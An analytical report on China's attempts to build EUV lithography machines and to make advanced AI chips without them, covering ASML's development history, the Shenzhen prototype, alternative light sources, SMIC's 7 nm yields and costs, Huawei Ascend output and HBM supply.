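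The wafer and the mask ride on separate stages, which sweep them past a narrow strip of light. In ASML's tests, each wafer had 96 fields of up to 26 by 33 mm. At 170 wafers an hour, the machine prints four or five fields every second. Under its specifications, layers printed by two machines of the same model must line up within 2 nm. ASML buys some of its stages and mask-handling equipment from the United States. More than 100,000 sensors and actuators, such as motors, help control the machine, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

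China has some experience with this part of the problem from building immersion DUV machines, which also need fast, accurate stages, though these don't have to work in a vacuum. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that Chinese production of these machines has moved towards limited commercial use.

### Masks, photoresist and software

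An EUV mask is a mirror with a pattern of light-absorbing material on top. A particle that lands on it can print the same fault in every field of every wafer. ASML aimed for less than one new particle per 10,000 wafers, and had roughly reached this by 2019.

A fab can also cover the mask with a pellicle, a film that keeps particles out of focus, but the film absorbs some of the light. The best film in 2018 let through 83 percent. Light crosses the film twice, on the way to the mask and back, so only 69 percent got through in total. ASML expected a film in 2020 that let through 88 percent, which would raise the total to 77 percent. Japanese companies supply much of this equipment. Hoya and AGC make most of the blank masks, Mitsui Chemicals makes pellicles, and Lasertec makes the machines that inspect the masks with EUV light.

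Photoresist also affects how powerful the source has to be. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as one from an immersion machine, so the same dose contains far fewer photons, and random variation in where they land leaves ragged edges. Engineers compare photoresists with a single number, and a lower one is better:

Z = resolution³ × roughness² × dose

Photoresists are compared by Z, which combines resolution, edge roughness and dose; a lower Z is better. For a given Z and resolution, halving the dose makes the edges of printed lines about 1.4 times rougher. The best Z in Fomenkov's yearly comparison fell by about half between 2013 and 2019, but the best photoresist of 2019 still needed 37 millijoules per square centimetre to print 16 nm lines. ASML quotes its machines' speed at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, so real output was probably below the advertised figure.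 A weaker light source would have lowered it further.

The fab also needs measuring equipment to find errors and software to correct them. ASML says it first shipped its own measuring system, YieldStar, in 2008. Its machines use software to predict, for example, how the mask will change shape as the light warms it. Chip-design software had to change as well. Jos Benschop, the head of ASML's EUV programme, told Hofman that chipmakers took one or two nodes to learn to use EUV fully. A Chinese fab with a perfect copy of the machine would still have to do much of this work itself.

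### How long ASML took

Japanese researchers printed the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and American national laboratories took up the idea soon after. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay the laboratories to develop the technology for industry. ASML started its own programme the same year. In 1998 it formed a European consortium with Zeiss and others, which began working with the American one in 1999.

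According to ASML's own history, the company assigned a small team to start building a prototype in 2001, though Reuters and heise online date the first working prototype to that year. In 2006 ASML shipped two demonstration machines, one to the research centre imec in Belgium and one to a university laboratory in Albany, New York. In ASML's press release (2006), an imec executive called EUV the most likely technology for patterns with a half-pitch of 32 nm. The Albany laboratory made the first full-field test chips in 2008, and ASML shipped its first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010.

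That machine was far too slow for a factory, mainly because its light source was weak. The figures below come from ASML, Fomenkov, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot. They mix different measurements, so the trend is more reliable than any single row.

| Year | Source power | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 10 W | Demonstration machines, with a different kind of source |
| 2010 | 1 W | First pre-production machine |
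| 2012 | Up to 11 W | Pre-production machines exposing wafers |
| 2013 model | 80 W | First production machine |
| About 2016 | 125 W | Next production model |
| 2018 | 250 W | Volume production |
| 2025 | 1,000 W | Demonstration only |
| Latest machines | 600 W | Volume production |

Source power doubled about once a year between 2010 and 2018, but ASML had planned for much faster progress. Its 2009 roadmap listed 60 wafers an hour for 2010 and 125 for 2012 (Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner, 2009). ASML's customers got 125 wafers an hour in 2018, when the source reached 250 W. An interview on TRUMPF's website calls 125 "the magic number" for cost efficiency. The latest machines process about 220 wafers an hour, according to TechSpot.

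Reliability improved at about the same time. By 2019 the sources were available more than 85 percent of the time over 13 weeks, and the droplet generators ran for over 700 hours on average. Customers' EUV machines processed more wafers between January 2018 and mid-2019 than in the previous seven years. Benschop had once predicted that volume production would begin in 2006, but Samsung sold the first phones with EUV-made chips in 2019. ASML shipped its 100th EUV machine in December 2020.

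ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV over 17 years. heise online reports that the company almost ran out of money. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to help pay for the work, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American company developing the light source.

An imitator can skip part of this. ASML had to choose between several kinds of source and found out only later that flattening the droplet first gives much more light. These choices are now public, and an engineer could learn the size and speed of the droplets from Fomenkov's slides. Because commercial EUV exists, China isn't "starting from zero," Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who now works for the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters. How much time this saves depends on whether ASML spent longer choosing the design or making it work reliably. Fomenkov dates the choice of tin and a carbon dioxide laser for industrial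 use to 2006. The source reached 250 W twelve years later, so making it work probably took longer.

### What a dismantled machine reveals

China can't buy a whole EUV machine to take apart. But outside suppliers provide about 80 percent of the value of ASML's parts and materials, and some of those parts reach the second-hand market. Banks auction old chipmaking equipment, and Chinese sites were auctioning older ASML lithography machines as recently as October 2025. Intermediary companies sometimes hide who the buyer is, according to Reuters' sources.

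About 100 recent graduates in China take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to put them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. This can teach them each part's shape and material, how the parts connect, and the order of assembly. They can also find out which company made a part and try to buy another.

But a finished part is poor evidence of how somebody made it. An engineer can cut through a Zeiss mirror and measure its layers but won't learn how Zeiss kept them even across the whole surface. Copiers also can't easily tell which dimensions have to be exact, so they have to make every part more accurate than necessary or find out by trial and error. The machine's software contains settings for its own particular parts, and these may be wrong for a copy. Reassembling a component successfully shows only that the original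 parts still work together.

Hired engineers can fill some of these gaps because they remember what failed. Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. In 2019, China started an aggressive campaign to recruit chip experts abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Recently retired, Chinese-born engineers were prime targets because they knew a lot and had fewer professional constraints.

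One of the best-known recruits is Lin Nan, whom Reuters describes as ASML's former head of light source technology. His team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. According to Asia Times, he was a scientist in ASML's research division until 2021, and no public information connects him to the secret project in Shenzhen.

Former ASML staff would know most about ASML's own work, particularly the light source and how the parts fit together, and much less about how Zeiss makes a mirror. This may be one reason the Chinese prototype produces light but lags in optics. Some of ASML's service engineers specialise in particular modules, and ASML says it restricts EUV knowledge to selected employees, so a handful of recruits probably wouldn't know the whole machine.

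Stolen files are most valuable when they contain software, because a copy works as well as the original. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment in a case over software for correcting mask patterns. Reuters reports, citing court documents, that the defendant, a former engineer, declared bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support. In its 2022 annual report, ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data on its technology. ASML didn't think the theft mattered much to its business, though it had reason to reassure its shareholders.

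Running the machine takes additional knowledge. An ASML system is worth little without ASML's staff to set it up and maintain it, heise online argues. Intel says ASML's newest EUV model arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading its machines in 2025. Its engineers work around the clock and solve about 95 percent of problems locally, with help from a library of earlier cases. A Chinese maker would have to build such a library from its own machines' breakdowns.

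### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It was producing EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The team included former ASML engineers working under false names. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, with thousands of engineers. The engineers failed to match the size of ASML's machine, so they built one many times larger that fills nearly a whole factory floor. They took components from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand. They also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, according to two sources. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

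The Shenzhen prototype's main weakness is its optics. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got EUV light into the optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Reuters gave no figures for source power, resolution or alignment, so it is hard to match the prototype to a stage in ASML's history. ASML's demonstration machines printed test chips about two years after delivery, which suggests that the Shenzhen machine was behind them when Reuters described it.

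Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but other evidence makes it fairly likely that the project exists. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticised the report but did not deny that the laboratory existed. In October 2026 Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date, according to a Russian news report, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

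Chinese media had described a similar machine in March 2025, at a Huawei site in Dongguan. In that account, the Harbin Institute of Technology supplied the light source, the Changchun institute supplied the optics, and SMEE assembled the machine. Dongguan is next to Shenzhen, so this could be the same project.

A single machine built from salvaged parts could show that the design works and help engineers learn from it. It is weak evidence that China can build dozens, because the supply of old ASML components is limited. According to one source, the project aims to make advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines, so most of the work would remain even after the prototype printed a working chip.

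### The light source shown in Shanghai

Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2024, showed a prototype EUV source at a Shanghai industry fair in October 2026. The company claims the source has an output of more than 15 W, 90 percent Chinese components and over 100 hours of continuous running. Employees expected preparations for mass production to take three to five years. SMIC's investment arm is among the company's backers, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026).

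The company didn't say where it measured the 15 W. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* presumes that it measured at the plasma, because it hasn't shown a complete system for collecting the light. The other specifications support this. The source converts more than 2 percent of its 1,000 W laser's power into EUV, so it makes more than 20 W at the plasma. With ASML's losses, 15 W at intermediate focus would require nearly 80 W at the plasma, or almost 8 percent of the laser's power. A start-up with a small laser is unlikely to beat ASML's 6 percent.

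If the 15 W is measured at the plasma, about 3 W would reach intermediate focus with a collector as good as ASML's. Commercial machines passed 250 W in 2018 and now use about 600 W. Running the source for a hundred hours at its highest rate of 20,000 pulses a second would produce about 7 billion pulses, while ASML's collectors lasted more than 100 billion in 2019.

The prototype was not running at the fair, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its figures. The 90 percent could refer to the number of parts or to their value. Langdao also has a high-power model that it says has passed a proof of principle, but the company has not published the model's power.

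Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that the Korean company Esol could also claim to have printed a pattern with its own EUV source, but that this "has little significance for commercial chip production". He thinks China may be publicising such prototypes to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

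The source could still be useful well before it reaches factory power. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese companies could use it to develop photoresist, study mask inspection, and test collectors and mirrors. Otherwise, China would have to do this work without a reliable supply of EUV light.

### Other ways to make EUV light

Chinese researchers are also trying light sources that differ from ASML's. Lin Nan's team uses a solid-state laser, which produces its beam in a crystal instead of a gas. In a 2025 paper, the team reported converting 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV and suggested that 6 percent was theoretically possible. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the laser will reach 6 percent, since it reports that near-infrared lasers like Lin's achieve under 30 percent of the theoretically predicted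 efficiency in practice.

Solid-state lasers need less electricity than carbon dioxide lasers. *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency* (Nagahama, Nishimiya and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficiency of 10 to 15 percent for a solid-state type with a longer wavelength than Lin's, compared with about 3 percent for carbon dioxide lasers. By splitting one beam into two, the team raised the share of laser energy converted to EUV from 2.6 to 3.6 percent. With a 10 percent efficient laser, 0.36 percent of the electricity would become EUV, twice the share for a carbon dioxide laser with 6 percent conversion. But lasers of this type have so far reached an average power of only 270 W, and a fab needs many kilowatts. Lin's laser, at 3.42 percent conversion, would have to deliver about 38 kilowatts to the tin to match the 250 W machines.

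The Harbin team vaporises tin with a laser and then heats it with an electric discharge. Chinese media report a power of about 100 W, though it is unclear where the team measured this. ASML's demonstration machines used discharge sources in 2007, but the company chose heating the tin with a laser for volume production, partly because it expected that method to reach higher power. Some analysts think the physics will make the Harbin source hard to scale up too.

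A particle accelerator could avoid tin entirely. In a free-electron laser, electrons travelling at almost the speed of light pass through a row of magnets that makes them wiggle and give off light. Its wavelength is

wavelength = u × (1 + K²/2) / (2 × n × γ²)

where u is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats, K is a measure of the magnets' strength, γ is the energy of the electrons relative to their energy at rest, and n is the harmonic, a whole number. For the same wavelength, a higher harmonic needs less electron energy, in proportion to 1/√n, and so a smaller accelerator. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Cavity-based compact light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography*, use this to propose a machine that would need only 0.33 billion electronvolts and produce about 2 kilowatts. This is an estimate for a design that nobody has built.

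A Tsinghua University group has proposed a different kind of accelerator source, in which very short bunches of electrons circulate in a ring. A 2021 experiment in Berlin showed that the basic mechanism works. In the United States, the start-up xLight is developing a free-electron laser meant to supply light to existing scanners, and in December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in the company. Accelerators are large, but one might serve several scanners, and there would be no tin to foul the collector.

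A particle accelerator would replace only the light source, which limits how much it would help China. A powerful one could make up for mirrors that reflect too little light, but not for mirrors that blur the pattern. If optics are holding back the Shenzhen machine, accelerators would mostly help with a problem China is already closer to solving.

### Printing without EUV mirrors

Two other methods avoid EUV mirrors. One is X-ray lithography, which uses a wavelength of around 1 nm. Mirrors that could shrink a pattern at that wavelength are extremely hard to make, so earlier systems shone the X-rays straight through a mask held just above the wafer. The pattern on the mask then has to be as small as the pattern on the chip, while the pattern on an EUV mask can be four times larger. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s but gave it up, partly because of the masks.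 In October 2025, the American start-up Substrate announced a new X-ray system that uses a particle accelerator as its X-ray source. It showed patterns it had printed, but these are weak evidence about the system's speed, alignment or yield.

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into liquid photoresist and hardens it with ultraviolet light. The machine needs no EUV source and none of Zeiss's mirrors, so it should be much easier to copy. Canon started selling one in 2023 and says it can print lines 14 nm wide. The template touches the wafer, though, so a trapped particle can damage it, and the damage then repeats in later prints. The template must also have features as small as the chip's. Memory chips can tolerate more defects than most because they include spare rows of cells. The method suits large AI accelerators less well, since their yield falls steeply as defects increase.

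## What Chinese chipmakers produce without EUV

While engineers in China work on EUV and its alternatives, Chinese fabs already make AI chips on immersion scanners bought from ASML. SMIC is the only Chinese contract chipmaker that mass-produces 7 nm logic chips, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Teardowns of phone processors provide good evidence of how finely SMIC can print, since anyone can buy a phone and cut its chip open. Evidence of how many working chips it makes, and at what cost, is weaker and comes mostly from unnamed sources and analysts' models.

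### SMIC's 7 nm processes

SMIC's first 7 nm chips, made on its N+1 process, appeared in Bitcoin mining machines in 2022. Its next process, N+2, was first used in 2023 for Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor, and later for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that the Kirin 9030, which Huawei released in late 2025, was made on N+3, a new version of SMIC's 7 nm process. Some observers thought the chip was made on a 5 nm process, but the report found that N+3 was well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

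The research firm SemiAnalysis took the same chip apart. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares it with a cheap phone processor that TSMC made on N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. SMIC fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than N6's 107.7 million. TSMC began making N6 chips around the end of 2020, so SMIC reached that density about five years later.

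The finest wires on Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes, are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm on Intel's latest laptop processors. Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison true but cherry-picked, because it covers only the lowest of more than a dozen layers of wiring. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more whole-number arithmetic on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, but transistor density clearly overstates how good SMIC's process is.

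Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports that TechInsights saw little improvement in the basic dimensions of the transistors between N+2 and N+3, but Ahmad and Wagner measured a 9.5 percent reduction in the distance between transistor gates. Ahmad and Wagner worked from a handful of cuts and warn that their smallest measurements are approximate. On the TSMC chip, for example, they got 34 nm for a distance that other sources usually give as 33 nm. An error that small wouldn't explain the disagreement, so the two laboratories may just differ on how much improvement counts as little.

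### How immersion scanners reach 7 nm

In one exposure, an immersion scanner can print lines with centres as close as about 80 nm in practice, though the theoretical limit is about 72 nm. Most of the dense layers on a 7 nm chip need closer spacing, so SMIC prints lines farther apart than the chip needs and then splits them.

For the lowest layer of wiring, the scanner probably prints lines 130 nm apart, which is well within its resolution. Each round of side-wall deposition halves the spacing, so two rounds bring it to 32.5 nm. The wires in the finished chip alternate between widths of 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with two rounds.

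The spacings in this table are in nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner measured those for N+3. The N+2 spacings follow from the reductions they report, and the N+4 spacings are their guess at a process that SMIC has not announced.

| Layer | N+2 | N+3 | How SMIC probably prints it on N+3 | Possible N+4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest wiring (M0) | 40 | 32.5 | Lines 130 nm apart, split in four | – |
| Next layer (M1) | 42 | 38 | Lines 76 nm apart, split in two | 36, probably split in four |
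| Next layer (M2) | 42 | 40 | Lines 80 nm apart, split in two | 35, split in four |
| Middle layers (M4 to M6) | – | 80–82 | One exposure | – |

This shows why 5 nm is so difficult. On N+3, M2 is at the practical limit for splitting in two, and M1 is already past it. With M1 lines 36 nm apart, splitting in two would require the scanner to print lines 72 nm apart, the theoretical minimum, so SMIC would probably have to split them in four as well. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that such a process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm. They expect developing it to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3.

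Splitting in four could in principle give lines as close as 18 nm, so immersion light is fine enough for 5 nm. The trouble is that errors add up. The American Enterprise Institute's figures for the critical layers imply 12 to 36 extra exposures per wafer. Suppose that each extra exposure, with the etching and coating that go with it, ruins 2 percent of the chips. After 36 of them, a process that would otherwise yield 80 percent would yield about 39 percent:

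0.80 × 0.98^36 = 0.39

David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers have reached the limit of their tools. "They are not able to shrink any more," he told reporters for an article that appeared in Hindustan Times. By contrast, an analysis on the website of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, forecasts that SMIC will move to N+4 in time for a Huawei accelerator in late 2028, increasing density by about 20 percent. SMIC has produced three versions of the process since 2022, so one more seems more likely than not. It is much less certain that SMIC could make large AI chips on N+4 with an acceptable yield.

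### How many of the chips work

Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older lithography at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent, Hindustan Times reports. 3DTested, citing Bloomberg, gives a yield of 20 percent for the AI chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei. The American Enterprise Institute gives yields "as low as 20 percent" for SMIC's 5 nm process.

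These figures don't come with a chip size, which makes them hard to compare. Huawei's Ascend 950 contains two logic dies (a die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer) of about 4 square centimetres each. The older Ascend 910C has two of about 6.65 square centimetres. Suppose that the 40 percent applies to a die from the 950. The formula for random defects then implies 0.23 fatal defects per square centimetre. On the same production line, a die from the 910C would yield

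e^(−6.65 × 0.23) = 22 percent

So yields of 40 and 20 percent could both be accurate for the same process. The saving in wafer area would also explain why Huawei made the dies smaller, since each working 910C would use about 60 square centimetres of wafer and each working 950 only about 20. Spare cores would raise both yields, but the difference between the two designs would still be large.

A teardown can't reveal yield, because the laboratory examines only chips that worked. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expects "significant yield challenges" on SMIC's N+3 process, according to 3DTested, but he infers this from how tightly SMIC packs the wiring. Insiders could know the actual yield, but readers can't tell which product they mean, when they last saw the data, or whether they would gain from a high or low figure.

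### The cost of one good chip

The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's. It puts this next to the 20 percent yield without stating whether the premium applies to a wafer or to a working chip. The difference is large, because

cost of a good chip = cost of a wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

With a premium of 45 percent and a TSMC yield of 80 percent, SMIC's cost for a good chip of the same size comes out as follows:

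| What the 45 percent premium covers | SMIC's yield | SMIC's cost per good chip, as a multiple of TSMC's |
|---|---|---|
| The wafer | 40% | 2.9 |
| The wafer | 20% | 5.8 |
| The good chip, with yield already included | Either | 1.45 |

The last row is hard to believe. If the premium already included a 20 percent yield, a SMIC wafer would cost only 36 percent as much as a TSMC wafer, despite needing more exposures, etching and coating. With a 40 percent yield, it would cost 73 percent as much. Subsidies and lower wages might explain some of that, but the premium probably leaves out yield, which would mean a working chip costs SMIC about three to six times as much as it costs TSMC. The underlying estimate dates from March 2025, before anyone could buy an N+3 chip, so it was partly a forecast.

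SMIC may not charge its customers the full cost. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in August 2026 that there was "still a big gap" between industry-leading wafer prices and SMIC's own. He was describing SMIC's business as a whole, which is mostly older chips, so his remark is weak evidence about its 7 nm prices.

Even a sixfold cost would matter less than it sounds for AI accelerators. About 143 dies the size of the 950's fit on a wafer, so 57 work at a 40 percent yield. If a wafer costs $15,000, a round number for illustration, the two dies in each accelerator cost about $530 together at that yield and about $1,050 at 20 percent. Epoch AI assumes that the best version of the Ascend 950 sells for around $20,000, so halving the yield would add less than 3 percent of the price. Halving the yield matters mainly because it halves the number of accelerators that the same production line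 can supply.

SMIC's process is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from wafer start to finished, packaged chip, compared with about three months on similar processes at TSMC. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer to learn whether a change has worked.

### Where the Ascend chips came from

Huawei's accelerator sales before 2026 are poor evidence of what SMIC can make. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. It puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly the one-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. These accelerators needed roughly two million dies, so the TSMC dies could have supplied all of them, though SMIC made some of the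 dies Huawei used.

Teardowns are a good way to find out who made an accelerator's parts. One laboratory opened a Huawei 910C and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK hynix, which Huawei would not have announced. But one teardown can't show what share of other 910Cs had the same parts.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, so 2026 is the first year in which Ascend output is a fair measure of Chinese chipmaking. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds, and The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects the same number.

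Epoch AI's estimate is about twice what an earlier account implies. Late in 2025, unnamed sources described a Huawei plan for roughly 1.6 million dies in 2026, up from at most one million in 2025 (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). At two dies each, that is enough for 800,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's estimate counts accelerators, not dies, and implies about three million dies. Huawei may have raised its plans, or the sources may have left out the TSMC stockpile.

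Each Ascend is also much weaker than an Nvidia chip. By Epoch AI's figures, the 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. That comparison is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI thinks the real gap is wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

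Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations of AI accelerators. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, published by the state-run Global Times, that Huawei has moved the next one, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. SMIC's process will hardly improve in that time, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. If so, each accelerator will use more wafer area.

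### Could 90 scanners make several million wafers?

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could support production of several million 7 nm wafers. ASML shipped 129 of these machines worldwide that year, and the institute assumes 70 percent of them, or about 90, went to China. A scanner that exposed 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year, would make 2.4 million exposures, and 90 scanners would make 216 million.

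The result depends on how many immersion exposures each wafer needs. The institute doesn't publish that number, but its description gives a range. If only the dozen critical layers need immersion, at four exposures each, a wafer takes 48. If all of the 80 or so lithography steps use it, along with 36 extra exposures, a wafer takes 116. No fab runs its scanners at full speed all year, so the table also includes a lower rate, assumed to be 60 percent of full speed.

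| Exposures per wafer | Wafers a year at full speed | Wafers a year at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 116 | 1.9 million | 1.1 million |

The estimate is plausible as an upper limit, but probably too high for a real fab. It also assumes that all 90 machines are used only for 7 nm chips, but China uses the same kind of scanner to make memory and about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips.

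SMIC's actual capacity is far smaller. Patel and colleagues estimate it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Producing the 2026 volume, 720,000 wafers a year, would take between 24 and 58 scanners running at 60 percent of full speed. By an estimate that Hindustan Times cites, the stock of DUV machines in Chinese fabs has more than doubled since late 2023, to 340 or more. That count probably covers only immersion machines, since ASML ships more than 340 DUV machines of all kinds in a single year.

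China therefore seems to have several times as many scanners as its 7 nm production needs. Patel and colleagues' capacity figure of 60,000 wafers a month is an estimate, because SMIC reports only a total for all its processes. That total was 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or about 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers that advanced chips use, so the estimate would be about an eighth of it. SMIC's record revenue does not show that it is making more AI processors, since Zhao said the growth came mainly from other chips, such as the power-management parts that data centres also need.

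Ascend production needs only a small part of even this capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which contain 2.14 million dies. At 57 good dies per wafer, SMIC would use about 37,500 wafers, or roughly 3,100 a month, which is 5 percent of the estimated capacity. If the yield were only 10 percent, the share would still be about a fifth.

Industry reports suggest that logic chips are scarcer than this capacity estimate implies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7 nm production a more immediate constraint than design skill. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, Huawei's accelerators and Huawei's phones all compete for the same wafers. Phone processors may be taking most of the capacity because they are small and more profitable for SMIC, or the estimate may be too high. In either case,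 Huawei has a strong claim on the available capacity, and smaller designers probably feel the shortage first.

More Chinese fabs may soon be able to make advanced chips. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, which Ahmad and Wagner say the government ordered, and Huawei is building its own fabs. If these fabs start production, export rules that name only SMIC will cover a smaller share of China's 7 nm output.

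### Memory is the tighter limit

Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that HBM, not logic, limited Ascend production. They point out that Chinese officials asked Washington to relax controls on HBM, but not on lithography tools or access to TSMC. Samsung had shipped 11.4 million stacks of HBM to China, seven million of them in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and their taking effect. Including shipments from other suppliers, China received about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

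They predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it found more foreign HBM. By Epoch AI's estimate it is beating that, largely because it designed half of its accelerators to do without HBM. This is how the 1.5 million divide:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper, slower DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM from the stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
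| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese firm | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR moves only 1.6 terabytes a second between its memory and its processor, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR for the stage in which a language model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. When the model writes its answer, it has to fetch its parameters from memory again for every word or part of a word, so slow memory leaves the processor waiting.

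By this count, Chinese HBM went into only 16 percent of Huawei's accelerators, and Epoch AI assumes the foreign stockpile will run out by the end of 2026. Patel and colleagues had forecast about two million stacks from CXMT that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's figure, though the two estimates may share data. Even 240,000 could be too many, since *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

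CXMT plans to start limited production of HBM3E, the type that brings in most of the world's HBM revenue, even though only 20 to 30 percent of its output works. SK hynix's yield is around 70 percent, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said CXMT's version performed more like SK hynix's previous generation, HBM3. A company that sells memory at such a low yield must have customers who can't get it elsewhere, which fits reports that smuggled HBM costs several times the normal price.

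Some of the difficulty comes from stacking. If a stack of eight chips works only when every layer does, and layers fail independently, the stack's yield is the yield of one layer raised to the eighth power. A stack yield of 70 percent means that 96 percent of layers succeed, and a stack yield of 25 percent means that 84 percent do. So CXMT could nearly triple its output by fixing a fault that affects about one layer in eight. CXMT's prospects are therefore better than the headline yields suggest, but some of its failures may come from the memory chips themselves, and those failures are harder to fix without better tools.

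More HBM alone wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Chinese production to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, the 2028 gaps mean Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory.

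### Keeping the imported scanners running

All of SMIC's 7 nm output depends on imported immersion scanners that ASML's staff help to maintain. A bill before Congress would ban that servicing. Nobody has published data on how fast the scanners fail without it, so any estimate of the effect has to rely on assumptions.

If a fifth of the working scanners failed each year and the fabs stripped them for spare parts, a fleet of 340 would shrink to 58 in about eight years and to 24 in about twelve. SMIC's advanced production might need 58. If half failed each year, the fleet would reach those sizes in two and a half and four years. In both cases China would have to move its best machines to 7 nm work and give up a lot of memory and 28 nm production, which the government might be unwilling to do.

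The machines would probably lose precision before they stopped working. A scanner whose alignment has drifted by a few nanometres can still print 28 nm chips, but it would ruin a layer that needs several precisely aligned exposures. Some parts also wear out, and few suppliers make them. Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California, makes light sources for these machines, so the US government could restrict repairs even if the Dutch government objected.

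The servicing ban could also help Chinese engineers learn more about ASML's machines. A lithography veteran using the pseudonym Lithos Graphein said in Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and study their data. Earlier, after the United States restricted the software that helps these scanners do multi-patterning, Chinese engineers reportedly went on building their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML machines.

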